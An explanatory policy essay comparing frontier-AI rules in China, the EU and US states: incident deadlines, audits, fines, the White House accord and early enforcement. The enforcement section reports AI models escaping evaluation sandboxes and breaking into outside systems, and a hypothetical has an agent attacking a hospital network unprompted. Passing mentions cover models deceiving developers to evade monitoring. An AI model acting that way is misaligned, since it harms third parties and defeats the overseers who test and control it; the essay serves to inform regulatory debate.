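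New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the version she signed in December 2025 would "impose broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this another unique state standard. The office could respond to new ways of cutting corners without waiting for the legislature.

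Illinois also copied much of California's law but added outside audits. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires these audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules for publishing audit results, which would at least let outsiders see whether the auditor found problems.

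All three states use a company's size and its model's computing power to decide which companies face the most requirements. Illinois also stops its cities from writing their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal government may try to block these laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order was intended to protect AI companies from differing state rules, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "inconsistent and costly".

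### The White House Accord

Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

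- controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The White House's AI industry accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with companies rather than regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

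The White House has since added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone knows what the audits must cover. A company that wanted an easy audit could use that month to find an undemanding auditor.

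The closest Chinese equivalent is the commitments that 17 companies made through the AI Industry Alliance in 2024. The accord is stricter, because the Chinese signatories didn't promise an outside audit or a board committee. American companies also face a greater legal risk if they break a public promise, since customers, investors or consumer regulators might accuse them of misleading people. But there is no public report on which companies kept the accord's terms, and a company that misses the December deadline won't be fined.

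### The main differences

The table compares binding laws, so it leaves out the accord. It includes the EU code because signatories use it to show they comply with the Act.

| | China | European Union | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Offering generative AI to the mainland public | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also depend on revenue above $500 million |
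| Checks before launch | Company's tests, then official questioning and filing | Company's tests; no official approval | Company's assessment; no official approval |
| Catastrophic-risk assessment | No general duty | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Yes, for large developers |
| Public disclosure | List of filed services; filing number on the product | Summary of training data | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
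| Incident deadline | Four hours for most companies after a relatively serious network incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; New York: 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No general duty | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | No AI-specific law | EU whistleblower law; AI Office reporting tool | Specific protection in California and Illinois |
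| Maximum fine | 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) under the Cybersecurity Law | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | California: $1 million per violation; New York: $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can challenge the regulator | The company, through an administrative appeal or lawsuit | The company, in the EU courts | The company, when the attorney general sues or by challenging the law |

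China's four-hour deadline comes from the CAC's 2025 rule on cybersecurity incidents, which concerns networks in general. The rule would cover a large data leak at an AI company, but it isn't designed for a model that deceives its operators.

The last row of the table covers companies that think a regulator has been too strict. Chinese companies have a legal right to sue the CAC, but a developer that depends on its goodwill for the next filing has a strong reason not to. It is much harder to challenge a regulator for being too lenient. Users can complain to the CAC or the AI Office, but they can't easily force either to act. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, though California's voters elect the attorney general and newspapers can ask why nothing has happened.

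The thresholds also leave gaps. Researchers often estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. That gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The model behind DeepSeek's breakthrough was trained with about a third of the compute that sets the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. It therefore wouldn't have automatically triggered the heaviest duties in either place, though the European Commission could have designated it as subject to the EU's. Newer models generally use more compute, but developers also keep learning to get the same abilities from less.

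California reserves its heavier duties for AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Zhipu and MiniMax were both on course to earn well below that in 2026, so they would have only the lighter duties even if they trained models above 10²⁶ operations. Companies that lose money and need a successful launch have some of the strongest reasons to cut corners, yet California requires less of them than of large, profitable companies. China's filing system has no such exemption for small companies.

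### One launch in three jurisdictions

Suppose a developer has finished an agent that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the agent, earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU code. It wants to publish the weights and also offer a hosted version, and a rival will launch next week. The developer's safety team says it needs three more weeks to test how much the agent would help an attacker.

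In China, the company must complete a filing before it opens the hosted version. This takes about two months in Beijing, so a developer that hasn't applied can't win the race there by skipping the tests. But officials mostly ask about forbidden or offensive content, so the agent could pass without the three weeks of hacking tests. The measures don't clearly require a filing for the weights, so the company could publish the weights immediately and open the hosted service later. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October might require permission before foreigners could download the agent, but they are still a draft.

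At release, the developer displays its filing number and labels AI-made content. Its decision to skip the tests would probably go unnoticed unless an employee talked or outside researchers downloaded the agent and tested it.

In the EU, the developer should have notified the Commission during training. It must assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks, even if it publishes the weights openly. Under the code, it must conclude that the risks are acceptable before release, with help from outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The code lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report on time. This extension applies only to the report, so a manager who launched the model and used those three weeks to finish the safety tests would be misusing it.

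The launch doesn't need the AI Office's approval. The office might notice that the interim report lacks hacking results, but only if someone reads it promptly and knows what to look for. The Commission could then order a recall, which would stop the hosted version and official downloads but not the copies already on other people's computers.

In California, the developer has to publish its transparency report by the day of release. If its framework promises specific hacking tests before every launch, skipping them breaks the law, but the company has a much better defence if the framework promises only "appropriate" tests. A rival, journalist or security researcher could read the report on release day and ask why it contains no results on cyberattacks. Employees who assess these risks could also report the skipped tests, with legal protection against retaliation.

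Suppose that a month later, a customer's agent breaks into a hospital's network without orders and shuts down its appointment system for a day, but nobody gets hurt.

If the incident was serious enough, the hospital would have to report it to Chinese authorities within hours. The developer's duty is less clear if the agent was running on the customer's own computers, but the developer would have to fix and report any security defect it found in its product. Under the EU code, the developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

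California might receive no report of the incident, because the state's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury, but not a day of cancelled appointments. New York uses almost the same wording, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The incident would count in both states if the agent had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's shorter deadline therefore doesn't apply to many of the incidents that would reveal a problem early.

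### Enforcement so far

An incident began testing the EU's powers almost as soon as they took effect. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

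Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. China's generative AI measures did not require MiniMax to notify the authorities when its M4 model attacked the company's own infrastructure.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models if necessary (quoted in Cornelißen,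 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

By mid-October, the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the rules' first enforcement test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission could argue that some of the models involved were already on sale, or that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk continues throughout a model's life. If the exclusion does cover these incidents, the EU will have a gap much like China's for models that cause harm before release.

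The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December and that the first formal proceedings could open that month. Faisal, citing a Bloomberg report, says the decision may slip into January.

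European officials also have reasons to be lenient. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She advised the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

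California's best-known case began in February 2026, when a nongovernmental watchdog group called The Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that the company had not put them in place.

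OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it didn't believe this model could do. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The complaint was possible because OpenAI had to publish its framework and had also published its assessment of the model. A Chinese watchdog could not make the same comparison, because only the company and the regulator see the test results in a filing. But OpenAI's defence also shows a weakness in SB 53. If a company can be punished for breaking its own promises, its lawyers will advise it to promise less and write vaguely.

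China has a much longer enforcement record than the EU or the United States, but none of its published cases concerned a model's dangerous abilities. The EU's inquiries are about such abilities, but none has led to a decision yet.

### Would the fines change the decision?

By the earlier calculation, a company of Zhipu's size would gain about 7.9 million yuan by launching 30 days early. China's maximum fine would deter the company only if the chance of punishment exceeded 79%. In the EU, the maximum fine is at least €15 million, or roughly 120 million yuan, so a chance of about 7% would be enough. A single California penalty of $1 million, or about 7 million yuan, is smaller than the gain, so launching early would be profitable even if punishment were certain.

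Larger companies gain more from an early launch, but the EU's maximum fine also rises with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or €300 million. California's maximum stays the same for companies of any size, although prosecutors could count several violations. This comparison assumes that regulators impose the maximum, which they seldom do for a first offence. It also leaves out China's stronger threat, the suspension of a service.

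### State checks or public disclosure

Supporters of checks before release can point out that a fine comes too late once criminals have downloaded a dangerous open-weight agent. A prior check could prevent this. It would also weaken the pressure to race, because if a developer and its rival both had to pass the same hacking test, neither would lose customers to the other by taking the time to do it properly.

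China has shown that officials can require companies to file before launch without stopping a large industry from growing. Regulators who can delay a launch have more influence over a manager than an attorney general who may sue two years later, and small companies can't avoid the filing by staying under a revenue threshold.

The main objection to checking AI services before release is that it limits only the shortcuts officials look for. Filing gives companies a strong reason to test for political content, but almost none to test whether an agent can attack a hospital. Companies will spend their limited testing time on the subjects that can delay them. The officials who review filings also work for a government that wants fast adoption and owns shares in DeepSeek. Because applications are secret, outsiders can't check whether officials let a favoured company through.

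Public disclosure has an advantage over filing with a regulator. A company that must publish its assessment of catastrophic risk has to carry one out or lie about it, and its own employees are best placed to expose a lie. Different readers also look for different problems, whereas only one official may see a filing, and that official may not think to ask about cyberattacks. Voluntary disclosure isn't enough, since Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their models.

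But disclosure works only if someone with power reacts, such as a prosecutor, a large customer or an investor. Few people can tell a demanding hacking test from an easy one, and a company that published a poor result could still release the model the same day. The Midas complaint attracted press attention, but OpenAI had already released the model it concerned.

China's system probably restrains companies better on forbidden content, missing labels and sexual material involving minors, because officials test for some of these problems before launch and punish many of them afterwards. The EU has better rules on paper for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It requires companies to assess these risks, gives officials a right to see the assessments, and backs that right with fines large enough to affect a company's decisions. American state laws also require large companies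 to assess these risks, but rely more on outsiders to notice when an assessment is poor.

None of the three systems makes a developer pass an official test of dangerous abilities before it publishes a model's weights. China's filing process already includes a waiting period and the power to refuse, so China could add such a test more easily than the EU or California could create one. It would have to extend filing to open weights, hire specialists to judge the results, and accept that some of its companies would launch later than their American rivals.
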